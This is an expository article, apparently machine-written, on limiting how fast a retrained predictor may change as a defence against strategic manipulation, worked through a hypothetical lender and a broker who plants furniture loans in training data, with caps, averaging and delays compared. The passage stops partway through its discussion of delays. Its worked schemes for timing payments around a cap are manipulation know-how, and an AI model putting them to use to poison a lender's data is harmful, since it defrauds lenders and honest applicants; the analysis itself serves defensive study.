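# Limiting how fast an AI model can change as a defence against strategic manipulation

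## What it means to manipulate a model that keeps learning

A predictor is a statistical model that uses past data to give a score, forecast or decision for each new case. Banks use predictors to assess loan applicants, and search engines use them to rank pages. When an organisation refits its predictor on new data, that data often comes from the people and firms it is used to judge. They can then alter what they show now to change how they are judged later. One proposed defence is a drift limit, which is any rule that restricts how far or how fast the predictor can change between updates. Whether a drift limit helps depends on what the manipulator is trying to change.

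### A lender and a broker

A hypothetical lender receives 20,000 loan applications a quarter. Its credit model gives points for features of the application, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. Every quarter, the lender retrains the model on its past loans. A broker brings in several hundred of the applicants, collects a fee for each approved loan, and coaches her clients on what to put in the form. Real brokers have been in a similar position. *Liar's Loan?*, by Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, used a large mortgage bank's records from 2004 to 2008 and linked the lower quality of broker-originated loans to an agency problem, in which the brokers' interests differed from the bank's.

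The broker's simplest service is to raise a weak client's score under the current model, which works even if the model never changes. For example, the client borrows money from a cousin, keeps it in a savings account for the week of the application, gets the points for savings and then returns the money.

The broker can also change the model itself, though this takes longer. Suppose that about 100 applicants a quarter have a small instalment loan from a certain furniture shop, and that the model gives no points for it. The broker pays 300 of her most creditworthy clients to take out the same loan before they apply. These clients would have been approved anyway, and they repay. When the lender retrains the model on their records, the data show that people with the shop's loan very rarely default, so the new model gives points for having one. The broker can then sell furniture loans to clients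 who would otherwise be rejected.

Both schemes count as manipulation because they change the data that the predictor receives without changing the quality it should measure. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, distinguishes causal features, which alter the real outcome when a person changes them, from proxy features, which do not. For example, getting another credit card does not make a person more creditworthy. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, track both the true and the declared value of a feature for each applicant, and call it faking when only the declared value changes.

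Retraining affects the two schemes in opposite ways. It makes the borrowed savings less effective, because the broker's weak clients default more often than real savers do, and once those defaults enter the training data, the model gives fewer points for savings. The furniture loans depend on retraining and would be a waste of money without it.

### Today's score and tomorrow's model

A drift limit restricts how much training data can change the next model, so it acts directly only on the furniture scheme. Borrowing savings doesn't involve retraining, so applicants could keep gaming the lender's model that way even if the lender froze it permanently.

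*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) documents gaming of this sort at a major European bank, using data on 242,011 consumer loan applications from May 2008 to June 2010. The bank computed a rating from hard data alone. Its loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could alter the entries and ask for a new rating. In one case an application was rated 12 when the cut-off was 11 (lower is better). The officer raised the client's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and cut the recorded liabilities from €23,000 to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then tried €19,000 for the liabilities, but the application failed again, so the officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

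Across the bank, the number of attempts per application jumped at the cut-off, and when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the jump moved to the new cut-off. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts was associated with default rates 10 to 15% higher, which is hard to explain if officers were only correcting typing errors. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), calls the manipulation widespread. Apart from the cut-off, the rating system did not change during the period, so a drift limit would have had no model changes to restrict.

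Many banks already use models that change only when the bank deliberately updates them. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises meetings with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. No bank allowed its models to keep learning by themselves after deployment. This is a strict drift limit, although the banks reported it in connection with explaining their models' decisions, not with manipulation. Keeping a model fixed may even help people who game its current score, because a known trick works for longer. Couto and colleagues treat the speed of retraining as one of the factors that determine the eventual outcome for lenders and applicants. Adding random noise to the decisions is a different defence, since it can reduce the immediate expected benefit of borrowing savings to get a better score.

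### The game between learner and applicant

The standard account of gaming comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. Strategic classification is a game between a learner, whom they call Jury, and a person it classifies, whom they call Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that labels every case $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject). Contestant sees $f$ and may change her features from $x$ to $\Delta(x)$, at a cost $c(x, \Delta(x))$. If $h(x)$ is the label that her original features deserve, the payoffs are

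$$\text{Jury: } \Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))] \qquad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}[f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))]$$

Contestant's best response is the change that gives her the highest payoff under the rule she faces. Going from rejected ($-1$) to accepted ($+1$) is worth 2 to her, so a rejected applicant makes the lowest-cost change that gets her accepted if it costs less than 2, and otherwise stays as she is.

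Jury is the Stackelberg leader, the player who commits first, and the other player then responds. Moving first helps a lender that anticipates the response. Suppose €5,000 of savings separates people who repay from people who do not, and applicants find it worthwhile to inflate their balances by at most €2,000. If the lender publishes a cut-off of €5,000, it accepts everyone with at least €3,000. If it publishes €7,000 instead, an applicant with €5,000 can still reach the cut-off, but one with €4,900 cannot. The lender then classifies every applicant correctly, though sound applicants with less than €7,000 have to inflate their balances to be accepted.

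This game ends after one round. Podimata also describes an online version in which the learner announces a new rule every round, but each applicant still responds to the current rule. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) notes that earlier work focuses on one-shot games or on repeated play against the same classifier. The broker who buys furniture loans, by contrast, is trying to influence a rule that nobody has announced yet.

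### Agents who can wait

A myopic agent, such as the client with the cousin's money, cares only about the present round. A patient agent accepts a loss now to influence later predictions, as the broker does when she pays for 300 furniture loans that win her nothing this quarter. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) focuses on patient agents, who choose worse actions today to mislead the learner.

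The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how patient an agent is. It is the present value of a payoff of 1 that arrives one round later. The agent maximises the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t v_t$, where $v_t$ is her payoff in round $t$. A low $\gamma$ can reflect impatience or, as Haghtalab and colleagues point out, doubt about whether she will still be participating in later rounds. They call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the discounted horizon, which is 10 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 33 when $\gamma = 0.97$.

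Suppose the furniture loans cost the broker €100 per client, or €30,000 in all, and the trick is worth €50,000 in fees once the model begins to reward it. *PDx* (2025), on credit models in digital lending, describes a common target: whether the borrower falls 90 days behind within 12 months of receiving the loan. The outcomes therefore take about four quarters to arrive, whatever the lender does, and the model cannot reward the trick before then. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, €50,000 four quarters away is worth about €32,800 today, so the scheme pays. One more quarter of waiting reduces that to about €29,500, which is less than the loans cost. But a broker with a discount factor of 0.97 would go ahead unless the wait reached 17 quarters, and few lenders would tolerate a credit model that far out of date.

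Patience also changes what the lender commits to. In the repeated game of Haghtalab and colleagues, the leader commits to a policy, a rule that chooses each action based on the history of play, and the agent knows this policy when she makes her plans. For the lender, the policy is a way of updating models, and a drift limit is part of it. The broker has to know about the limit for it to deter her, though a limit she doesn't know about can still make her scheme less effective.

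### Predictions that change their own data

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the data on which the predictor is later tested or trained. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two such effects in one of its examples, a bank. When the model predicts a high risk of default, the bank can charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Customers can also rearrange their finances to suit the model. Only the second effect can be manipulation, so performative prediction is a wider concept than gaming. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues, who founded the field in 2020, with showing that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

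*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the lender deploys that model. The lender retrains in a loop, fitting $\theta_{t+1}$ to data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$, deploying it, and collecting data again. A model is performatively stable if refitting it on the data its deployment produced returns the same model.

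The basic framework covers only part of the broker's manipulation. It assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use, and that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. The borrowed savings fit that assumption, but the furniture loans do not, because the model in use gives no points for them when the broker's clients take them out. A theory of patient manipulation must let expected future models affect today's data. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss versions with memory of past models, but that is not the same as foresight about future ones.

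### Why organisations are not just large individuals

A single applicant who took out a furniture loan to sway next year's model would change one record in 20,000, and might never borrow again. The broker's 300 clients make up only 1.5% of the quarter's applications, but they are 300 of the 400 applicants who hold a furniture loan, so most of what the lender learns about furniture loans comes from them. Her influence depends on her share of the evidence about one feature, which can be large even when her share of all records is tiny.

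Groups of ordinary users can try the same thing. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, study users who coordinate changes to shared data to steer a model, and observe that such efforts have usually been decentralised and fragmented. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, add that a collective must estimate its effect before it acts, since altering data carries risks, and must find a workable way to coordinate. This is much easier for a broker because she gives the instructions herself and pays for them.

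She also returns every quarter, so she, rather than strangers, gains from a changed model. She can also learn a good deal about the rule from several hundred decisions a quarter. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy, a common defence in credit scoring, is not robust because outsiders can often infer a classifier from its outcomes.

People who work for a large organisation can still be impatient, though. The loan officers whom Berg and colleagues studied earned bonuses on the year's lending volume, were ranked at least weekly, and bore no responsibility for a loan once they had made it. They therefore had good reason to game the current score rather than sacrifice anything to influence a later model.

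### Slowing a model, and measuring how far it moved

The lender can limit drift in four basic ways: cap the size of each update, average the newly fitted model with older versions, delay the use of new data, or retrain less often. Suppose every fresh fit would give ten points for a furniture loan and the current model gives none. The points in successive quarters would then be as follows.

| Rule | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
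|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cap of 2 points per update | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Average of 25% new fit, 75% old model | 2.5 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Two extra quarters of delay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Retraining once a year, next in quarter 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A cap or an average lets part of the effect through immediately and holds back the rest, whereas a delay or less frequent retraining holds back all of it and then lets it all through. This difference matters if the broker pays for furniture loans in only one quarter and each fit uses a single quarter's data. The model then moves only two points under the cap before turning back, but still moves all ten under the delay, two quarters late. The table also shows the drawback of the defence. If furniture loans really did indicate good payers, every shortfall from ten points would make the lender's model less accurate.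 A slowed predictor's tracking error is the accuracy it loses by lagging behind a real change.

Banks mix these forms in practice, mostly for other reasons. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with large American banks, institutions typically define in advance which "significant" changes to a model will trigger further validation, and this works as a soft cap. The same banks usually refit fraud models, where gaming of the current score is most intense, faster than credit models, because fraudsters keep changing their methods.

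Any cap needs a measure of model drift. Drift here means movement of the predictor itself, though practitioners often use the word for a change in the world, which is better called a shift in the data. The easiest measure is the distance between the old and new parameters. Performative prediction relies on this measure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a population $\epsilon$-sensitive if the distance between the data that two models bring about is at most $\epsilon$ times the distance between their parameters. But parameters can move a long way while predictions barely change. If two features are near-copies of each other, a refit can shift all the weight from one to the other and leave every applicant's score almost unchanged.

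The lender can instead measure the average change in predictions over a set of applicants. The broker's scheme adds ten points for 400 of 20,000 applicants, an average of 0.2 points, so a cap of half a point on the average would allow the whole scheme. A cap on the largest change for any single applicant would stop it if set below ten points.

The tools that FinRegLab describes cover parts of this. Some banks track a population stability index for each input, which detects shifts in the data but not changes in the model. Some also run swap-set analyses, which compare the people the new model would approve or reject with those the old one would. These would show a sudden increase in furniture-loan holders among the newly approved. Both swap-set analysis and the worst-case measure depend on whom the lender includes. If the lender tests the new model only on past applicants, and none of the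 weak ones held a furniture loan, neither check will detect the clients the broker plans to bring next quarter.

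## A cap on how far the model may move in one update

A cap is the most direct drift limit, and United States Medicare applies a related rule to the growth of risk scores. Take the one number that the broker wants to raise, the points for a furniture loan. If $m_{t-1}$ is the number of points before the update, $x_t$ the number that a fresh fit to the latest quarter would give, and $c$ the cap, the new number is

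$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \max(-c, \min(c,\; x_t - m_{t-1}))$$

When the fresh fit lies within $c$ of the current model, the lender adopts it in full. Otherwise the lender moves the model a distance $c$ towards it.

### Short and long campaigns

The arithmetic below is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose honest data would keep the model at 0 points, and the broker's furniture loans would put a model retrained without a cap at 10 in every quarter she pays for them. Each point earns her 1 unit of money per quarter. Each retraining uses a single quarter's data, and the example ignores the year it takes to find out whether a loan defaults. The cap is 1 point per update.

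Without the cap, she earns 30 from the three quarters in which she pays. With the cap, the model rises to 1, 2 and 3 points while she pays, then falls to 2, 1 and 0 after she stops. She earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9, so the cap removes 70% of her earnings.

If she pays for ten quarters, she earns a total of 100 with or without the cap. With the cap, she earns 45 less during the climb than she would from a freely retrained model. But the model then comes down as slowly as it went up, and she earns 45 during the descent without paying for any loans. The early loss and the later gain also cancel in any longer campaign.

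They cancel only if the broker values late money as much as early money. With a discount factor of 0.9, and counting the first paid quarter as period 1 (so that its earnings are already multiplied by 0.9), three paid quarters are worth 6.6 under the cap and 24.4 without it. Ten are worth 38.2 and 58.6. In general, let $D$ be the displacement that the manipulated data would support, $k = D/c$ the number of updates needed to cover it, and $S_n = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}$. A manipulator who pays for $n$ quarters in a row then keeps this share of what she would have earned without the cap:

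$$\frac{c \, S_{\min(n,k)}}{D}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the share rises from 10% for one paid quarter to 65% for ten, and stays at 65% however long she continues. At $\gamma = 0.97$ it levels off at 88%. The cap therefore works against people who are impatient or manipulate only briefly, but does little against someone who can wait. Haghtalab and colleagues, who study patient agents, use delays instead.

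The example has so far assumed that the furniture loans cost the broker nothing. Suppose they cost her 4 per quarter. If the model is retrained without a cap, she earns 10 for every 4 she spends, starting in the first quarter. Under the cap, $n$ paid quarters cost $4n$ and earn $n^2$ (for $n$ up to ten), so she loses 3 on a three-quarter campaign, breaks even at four quarters and gains 60 at ten. Having to keep paying for more than four quarters to make a profit should deter a broker who is short of cash or expects the lender to catch her. With a discount factor of 0.9, no unbroken campaign is profitable under the cap if the loans cost more than 6.5 per quarter, compared with 10 without the cap.

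### Averaging instead of capping

Suppose the lender instead gives each fresh fit a weight of 0.1 and the old model a weight of 0.9. Three paid quarters raise the model to 1, 1.9 and 2.71 points, much as they would under the cap. But after the broker stops, the points fade by only a tenth each quarter, so her undiscounted total is again 30, the same as with no drift limit. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 12.8, about twice her total under the cap.

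A cap can remove part of the influence of manipulated data, whereas averaging delays it. If she pays for just one quarter, she earns 1 under the cap, and the other nine points of the fresh fit have no effect. Under averaging she earns 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

Averaging works better than the cap against long campaigns. At a discount factor of 0.9, averaging leaves the broker 53% of her unrestricted earnings however long the campaign lasts. The cap leaves her a smaller share if she pays for seven or fewer quarters in a row, and a larger share if she pays for eight or more. Ten paid quarters are worth 30.9 under averaging and 38.2 under the cap. A lender that fears a short campaign would therefore prefer the cap, while one that faces a permanent but impatient manipulator would prefer averaging. Neither defence reduces the earnings of a manipulator who does not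 discount the future and keeps paying.

### Campaigns designed around the cap

The broker in these examples pays for a block of quarters and then stops, as if she didn't know about the cap. A broker who knows about it can do better.

Once the model has reached 10 points, she can pay every other quarter. The model falls to 9 when she skips a quarter and returns to 10 when she pays, so each payment brings her 19 over two quarters. Without the cap, the model would drop to 0 in the skipped quarter and each payment would bring her only 10. If she pays for ten quarters in a row and then twice more, every other quarter, she earns 138 under the cap and 120 without it. Spacing the payments also helps an impatient broker. At a discount factor of 0.9, it raises the highest quarterly cost at which manipulation can be profitable from 6.5 to more than 7.7.

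Spacing the payments works because the cap limits each quarter's update to at most one point, however far the fresh fit is from the model. A quarter of honest data that supports 0 points can therefore undo only one quarter of manipulation. The capped model behaves roughly like a running median, so someone who controls half of the quarters can hold it where she wants it. Averaging behaves like a running mean, so under averaging the broker gains nothing from spacing her payments, except that she postpones the cost.

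She can also spend less on data, because she doesn't need enough furniture loans to support 10 points when the model will only move to 1. Suppose the data cost 1.2 per quarter for each point they support. Without the cap, three quarters at 10 points cost 36 and earn 30, so she stays out. Under the cap, she can buy data that support 1 point, then 2, then 3, at a total cost of 7.2. She earns 9, because the model again passes through 2 and 1 on its way down. The cap has therefore made a small version of a losing scheme profitable, even at a discount factor of 0.9.

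Both tricks work because the model withdraws points slowly. The lender could instead let it add points slowly but withdraw them at once. Three paid quarters would then earn 6 and ten would earn 55, with nothing earned after the payments stop. But this one-sided cap works only if the lender knows which way the manipulator wants to push the model. A rival who wanted to make another broker's clients look risky would benefit from the fast withdrawals. And when honest data are noisy, a model that withdraws points faster than it adds them will give too few on average, which is hard on applicants who deserve them.

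A cap of 1 also lets the honest and manipulated models move apart by up to two points per update, because they can move in opposite directions. Suppose the points start at 0. Honest data would take them down to −10 because holders of the shop's loan have started to default, while the manipulated data would take them up to +10. After one update the honest model would be at −1 and the manipulated one at +1, and after three updates they would be six points apart. A lender that wants to limit the damage to one point per update therefore has to set the cap at half a point.

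The cap also slows repair. If the lender discovers the scheme when the model is at 10 and deletes the broker's records, the model will still take ten updates to return to 0. The lender can sensibly exempt corrections from the cap and restore an older version, but it then has to protect the exemption too, since anyone who can persuade it that honest data were fraudulent can trigger an unlimited move.

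### The cost in accuracy

Suppose furniture loans really begin to identify good payers, and the right number of points jumps from 0 to 10. The capped model is 9 points too low after the first update, then 8, then 7, and its absolute errors add up to 45 before it catches up. The averaged model is too low by 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, and its errors add up to 90.

The cap produces less accumulated error than averaging for jumps smaller than 19 points, and more for larger jumps. This is because its error grows roughly with the square of the jump, while the averaged model's error grows only in proportion to it. The cap is clearly better for small changes, since it lets through any change of up to one point per update without error, whereas averaging lags behind every change.

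A steady trend can be worse for a capped model than a jump. If the right number of points rises by 1.5 every quarter and the model may rise by only 1, the error grows by half a point per quarter for as long as the trend lasts. The averaged model also falls behind, but its lag never exceeds 13.5 points, because its updates get larger as the gap widens. The capped model is less accurate than the averaged model from the 26th update onwards.

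The table shows how the size of the cap affects both sides of the trade-off. The share kept applies to an unbroken campaign that lasts at least until the model reaches 10 points.

| Cap per update | Earnings from three paid quarters (30 without a cap) | Share kept, discount factor 0.9 | Share kept, discount factor 0.97 | Accumulated error after a real jump of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 82% | 94% | 20 |
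| 1 | 9 | 65% | 88% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 44% | 76% | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 25% | 59% | 195 |

Even a moderate cap achieves a lot against a three-quarter campaign, but the lender has to accept an accumulated error of 195 to cut a patient broker's earnings by two-fifths. The trade-off is best where honest change is slow and the manipulator needs to move the model a long way, because a cap just above the normal pace of change then adds almost no error in ordinary times. It is worst where the world sometimes changes as fast as a manipulator would like the model to change.

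### When a slower score learns more

All of this assumes the data is fixed, apart from the manipulation. If a slower model also leads people to behave more honestly, it regains some of the lost accuracy.

Economists have studied this problem for decades. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise whose current performance partly determines its future targets. Good results bring a reward now but a harder target later, so the enterprise must weigh the two, much as the broker weighs this quarter's costs against next year's model.

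Bonatti and Cisternas (2017), in *Ratings-Based Price Discrimination*, apply the same idea to a score. A consumer buys from a long sequence of firms, each of which sees only a rating built from her past purchases and uses it to set a price. Heavy buying suggests that she values the goods highly and leads to higher prices later, so she buys less than she otherwise would. The rating $Y_t$ changes according to

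$$dY_t = -\varphi Y_t \, dt + d\xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is the record of her purchases, including random error, and $\varphi$ sets how fast old purchases fade. A purchase made $s$ units of time ago has weight $e^{-\varphi s}$. A low $\varphi$ gives a slow rating, the continuous-time counterpart of averaging with a small weight on new data.

One value of $\varphi$ leads to the same outcome as showing the firms her complete purchase history. Bonatti and Cisternas find that a somewhat slower rating gives the firms more information, because it makes her purchases depend more closely on what she wants. For a small amount of slowing, this gain grows in proportion to the change, while the information lost by weighting the past too heavily grows only with its square. A faster rating gives the firms less information, both because her purchases depend less closely on what she wants and because the rating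 weights the past too lightly.

The later versions of the paper reach the same conclusion. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2019) reports that firms prefer scores that give past signals more weight than Bayes' rule would, and the discussion-paper version states that such scores maximise what the firms learn.

This is a good argument for a little slowing, and it answers the objection that any drift limit must make a predictor less accurate. It is less clear how far the argument applies to the lender. The rating is an average, not a capped model, and the result doesn't justify slowing it by a large factor. The consumer also distorts only her own record, to hide something true about herself, and affects only her own score, whereas the broker plants a false pattern in other people's records to change a rule that applies to everyone. Nor is more accuracy always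 good for the people being scored. In the 2017 version, the combined surplus of consumers and firms is highest when the rating contains no information.

### Learning from data that shift

Another body of research asks how well a learner can do when the data keep moving, whatever the reason. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, studies how well a predictor's past performance indicates its performance one step later. The quantity of interest is the gap between the average loss recorded over $T$ steps and the average loss that the same models would have had on the data of the following step. Under certain smoothness conditions, and leaving aside a term that is small when the learner's own actions are small, the expected gap is at most of the order of

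$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{C_T}{T}$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error. In the second, $C_T$ is the total distance the data distribution moves, measured in Fisher–Rao distance, which is larger when two distributions are easier to tell apart from samples. Zaichyk splits that distance into shifts that would have happened anyway and shifts that the learner's own actions cause. A record four times as long halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged if the distribution keeps moving at the same pace. Zaichyk also proves a matching lower bound for one class of processes, so no method can do better by more than a constant factor for that class.

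The word "drift" in the title refers to movement of the data, not of the model. If the data don't change, the second term is zero however much the lender changes its model, so a cap on the model cannot reduce that term directly. It might do so indirectly if changes in the model cause the data to move. Zaichyk notes that a policy that keeps adjusting to passing fluctuations can sustain this kind of movement, and that a policy that relies on a stable summary of its environment can reduce it. The bound offers no stronger support than this for a drift limit. The bound also doesn't measure what a manipulator gains, and the broker's 300 clients would add to $C_T$ in the same way as 300 honest borrowers with new habits.

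One of the paper's examples shows that slowness can improve accuracy. The quantity to predict alternates between $A$ and $-A$. A predictor that always repeats the last value loses $4A^2$ per step in squared error, while one that stays at 0 loses only $A^2$. With $A = 5$, those losses are 100 and 25. A model that starts at 0 and follows the data with a cap of 1 would lose 30.5 on average, close to the loss from staying at 0. Zaichyk uses the example to make a different point: one can't tell from the losses alone whether a predictor is doing as well as it can or failing to use a regular pattern. Similarly, a lender whose capped model has rising losses can't tell from them whether the cap, a manipulator or an unpredictable economy is responsible.

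The experiments are simulations. In a simple Gaussian model, the part of the gap due to shifting data was nearly proportional to $C_T/T$ (an $R^2$ of about 0.97). With a small neural network, a linear formula based on the record length and the two kinds of shift explained about 78% of the variation in the gap. Zaichyk also measured the shift through three coarse views of the data, which captured about 76%, 55% and 33% of its true rate. The stability indices that some banks keep for each input are also coarse views, so a stable index is only weak evidence that the data has not shifted.

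*RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) limits only how often the model updates, and does so to save computing resources. Its rule keeps a running total that rises with each update and falls a little at each time step. The model updates only when the expected benefit is large enough to outweigh this total. In the experiments, the rule estimates that benefit from how far the current loss is above the lowest loss so far and how much it has risen since the previous step.

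The main tests use image collections whose style changes over 250 time steps, for instance from photographs to cartoons. The model may update in one step out of ten on average. Piaseczny and colleagues compare their rule, RCCDA, with four others under the same budget: updating at random, updating at fixed intervals, and two rules that respond to rising losses. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, first for RCCDA and then for the best of the other four.

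| How the data shift | PACS (7 kinds of object) | DigitsDG (digits) | OfficeHome (65 kinds of object) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden bursts | 72.8 / 67.4 | 77.6 / 71.9 | 86.9 / 82.8 |
| Spikes at random times | 73.0 / 60.8 | 74.3 / 68.1 | 89.9 / 88.3 |
| Slow replacement in steps | 72.0 / 71.7 | 74.6 / 73.3 | 90.0 / 89.6 |
| Repeated slow waves | 67.0 / 61.8 | 65.0 / 63.6 | 87.5 / 86.3 |

The timing of updates matters most when the data change abruptly. On PACS with sudden bursts, updating at fixed intervals gave 65.1% accuracy, nearly eight points less than RCCDA under the same update limit. When the data were replaced slowly, the differences were well within the variation between runs. On customer reviews, where a model trained on one kind of product already worked fairly well on another, RCCDA reached 81.4% and the alternatives reached 79.2 to 80.0%, although the model could update in only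 one step out of a hundred. These figures compare ways to schedule a fixed number of updates. They don't measure how much the limit itself reduces accuracy, which would require a comparison with a model that updates at every step.

A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring the trade-off in a form of averaging. Piaseczny and colleagues trained one model only on new data after each shift, and another on a mixture of 80% new and 20% old data. When photographs first replaced cartoons, the mixture lowered accuracy on photographs from 78.3% to 71.7%, but raised accuracy on cartoons from 20.3% to 63.9%. When the cartoons later returned, the model trained on the mixture reached 79.8% accuracy on them, compared with 70.3% for the model trained only on new data. Keeping old data in the training mixture lowers accuracy when a change is new and lasting, but raises it when earlier conditions return.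 Earlier conditions also return when a manipulation campaign ends, though in these experiments the researchers scheduled every shift and nobody was trying to move the model.

A lender that wants to resist manipulation has reason to be wary of RCCDA's timing. The rule updates most readily after a sharp rise in the loss, and Piaseczny and colleagues consider the quick recovery that follows its main strength. A broker who could cause such a rise, for example by sending in a batch of clients whom the current model badly misjudges, might bring forward the update she wants. A single update might be all she needs, because the budget limits the number of updates but not how much the lender's predictions can change.

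## Delaying the use of feedback from patient agents

Unlike a cap, a delay keeps all manipulated data out of the model for a set time. A manipulator takes a loss now for a later gain, so a long enough delay should deter anyone who discounts the future. Haghtalab and colleagues work out how long the delay has to be and how much the learner loses by waiting.

### How a patient buyer misleads a seller

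A learner and an agent play a repeated game of $T$ rounds. In each round, the learner chooses an action $x$, the agent sees it and responds with $y$, and they receive payoffs $u(x,y)$ and $v(x,y)$ respectively, each between 0 and 1. The learner doesn't know the agent's payoffs and has to infer them from her responses. The agent knows both sets of payoffs and the learner's policy.

One application is a seller who offers the same buyer one item per round at a posted price. Suppose, for illustration, that each item is worth 0.8 to the buyer. The seller searches for this value by halving the range of possible values each round, starting with a price of 0.5 and moving to 0.75 if she buys or 0.25 if she refuses. A myopic buyer accepts every price below 0.8, so the price soon settles just under 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, her total gain is about 0.36.

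A patient buyer refuses the first offer. This costs her 0.3, but the seller concludes that her value is below 0.5 and never charges more than that again. If she buys in every later round, she gains at least 0.3 each time, or at least 2.7 in total. The seller's mistake is to act on her answer immediately, which makes a single refusal very valuable to her.

### How long the wait has to be

Haghtalab and colleagues call a policy $D$-delayed if the learner's action in round $t$ depends only on what happened up to round $t-D$. An ordinary learner, who uses each response in the very next round, has $D=1$. Under a $D$-delayed policy, nothing the agent does today can affect the learner's actions until $D$ rounds from now. The most she can hope for after that is a payoff of 1 instead of 0 in every round, for ever. Today, that is worth

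$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \gamma^{D+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

If this sum is no larger than some small number $\varepsilon$, the agent never has a reason to give up more than $\varepsilon$ in the present round. She may not choose her best response, but she will choose something within $\varepsilon$ of it. Solving for $D$ gives

$$D \ge \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

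The table shows the shortest delay, in rounds, that satisfies the exact condition. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this delay is 66 rounds at a discount factor of 0.9 and 917 rounds at 0.99. Haghtalab and colleagues state a simpler formula, $D = \lceil T_\gamma \log(T_\gamma/\varepsilon) \rceil$, where $T_\gamma = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the discounted horizon. This formula gives slightly longer delays of 70 and 922 rounds.

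| Discount factor | Discounted horizon | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 66 | 88 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 191 | 267 | 342 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 | 917 | 1,146 |

The required delay increases much more with the agent's patience than with a tighter tolerance. At a discount factor of 0.9, making the tolerance ten times smaller adds 22 rounds to the delay, while an agent with a horizon ten times longer requires a delay about fourteen times as long.

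For a lender that retrains every quarter, 66 rounds take sixteen and a half years. Retraining monthly would make the wait longer. A discount factor of 0.9 per quarter is about 0.965 per month, for which the formula gives 227 months, or nearly nineteen years. This is because the agent gives up less when it sacrifices a month's payoff instead of a quarter's, while the future it hopes to influence is as large as before.

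These delays are so long because the bound covers the worst case, in which sacrificing just over 0.01 gets an agent the maximum payoff in every later round. The broker's furniture loans had a much smaller, one-off return, so a delay of five quarters was enough to deter her at the same discount factor. A lender that can estimate the costs and returns of manipulation could therefore use a much shorter delay than the theorem requires, but it would be relying on that estimate, whereas applying the theorem requires only the discount factor.

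A short delay has no obvious advantage over a cap. At a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of four extra quarters would leave the broker 66% of her earnings from free furniture loans, however long her campaign lasts. The one-point cap left her about the same share in a long campaign and much less in a short one.

### Delay and retraining in batches

Many organisations collect data in batches and retrain after each one. Haghtalab and colleagues call a policy $B$-batched if, throughout each batch of $B$ rounds, the learner uses only data from earlier batches. Every $D$-delayed policy is also $D$-batched, but a $D$-batched policy may not be $D$-delayed, because a response in the last round of a batch can affect the learner's action in the next round. For example, a broker who knows that the lender retrains every January can buy her furniture loans in December, so that they affect the model soon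 afterwards.

The learner can easily close this gap by running two copies of the batched policy, one for the odd-numbered batches and one for the even-numbered ones. The agent's actions in batch 1 then have no effect until batch 3, at least $B$ rounds later. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this at most doubles the learner's losses. They therefore treat delay and batching as nearly the same design problem, and batched algorithms are often easier to design and analyse. In practice, a lender that retrains once a year needs to add a delay between the end of data collection and the release of the new model. Otherwise, the actions people take late in the year would affect the model they face almost immediately.

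Batching also lets the learner use the waiting time. In the pricing problem, the seller tries one exploratory price and then, until the wait is over, charges a safe price that he already expects the buyer to accept. He acts on her answer to the exploratory price only after the wait. Waiting costs him less and less, because the safe price rises towards her true value as he learns.

### Learning from answers that are slightly wrong

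The delay prevents large lies but not small ones. If the price is 0.795 and the item is worth 0.8 to the buyer, refusing costs her only 0.005, so she may well refuse. A seller who took that refusal as proof that she values the item below 0.795 would permanently rule out the correct price.

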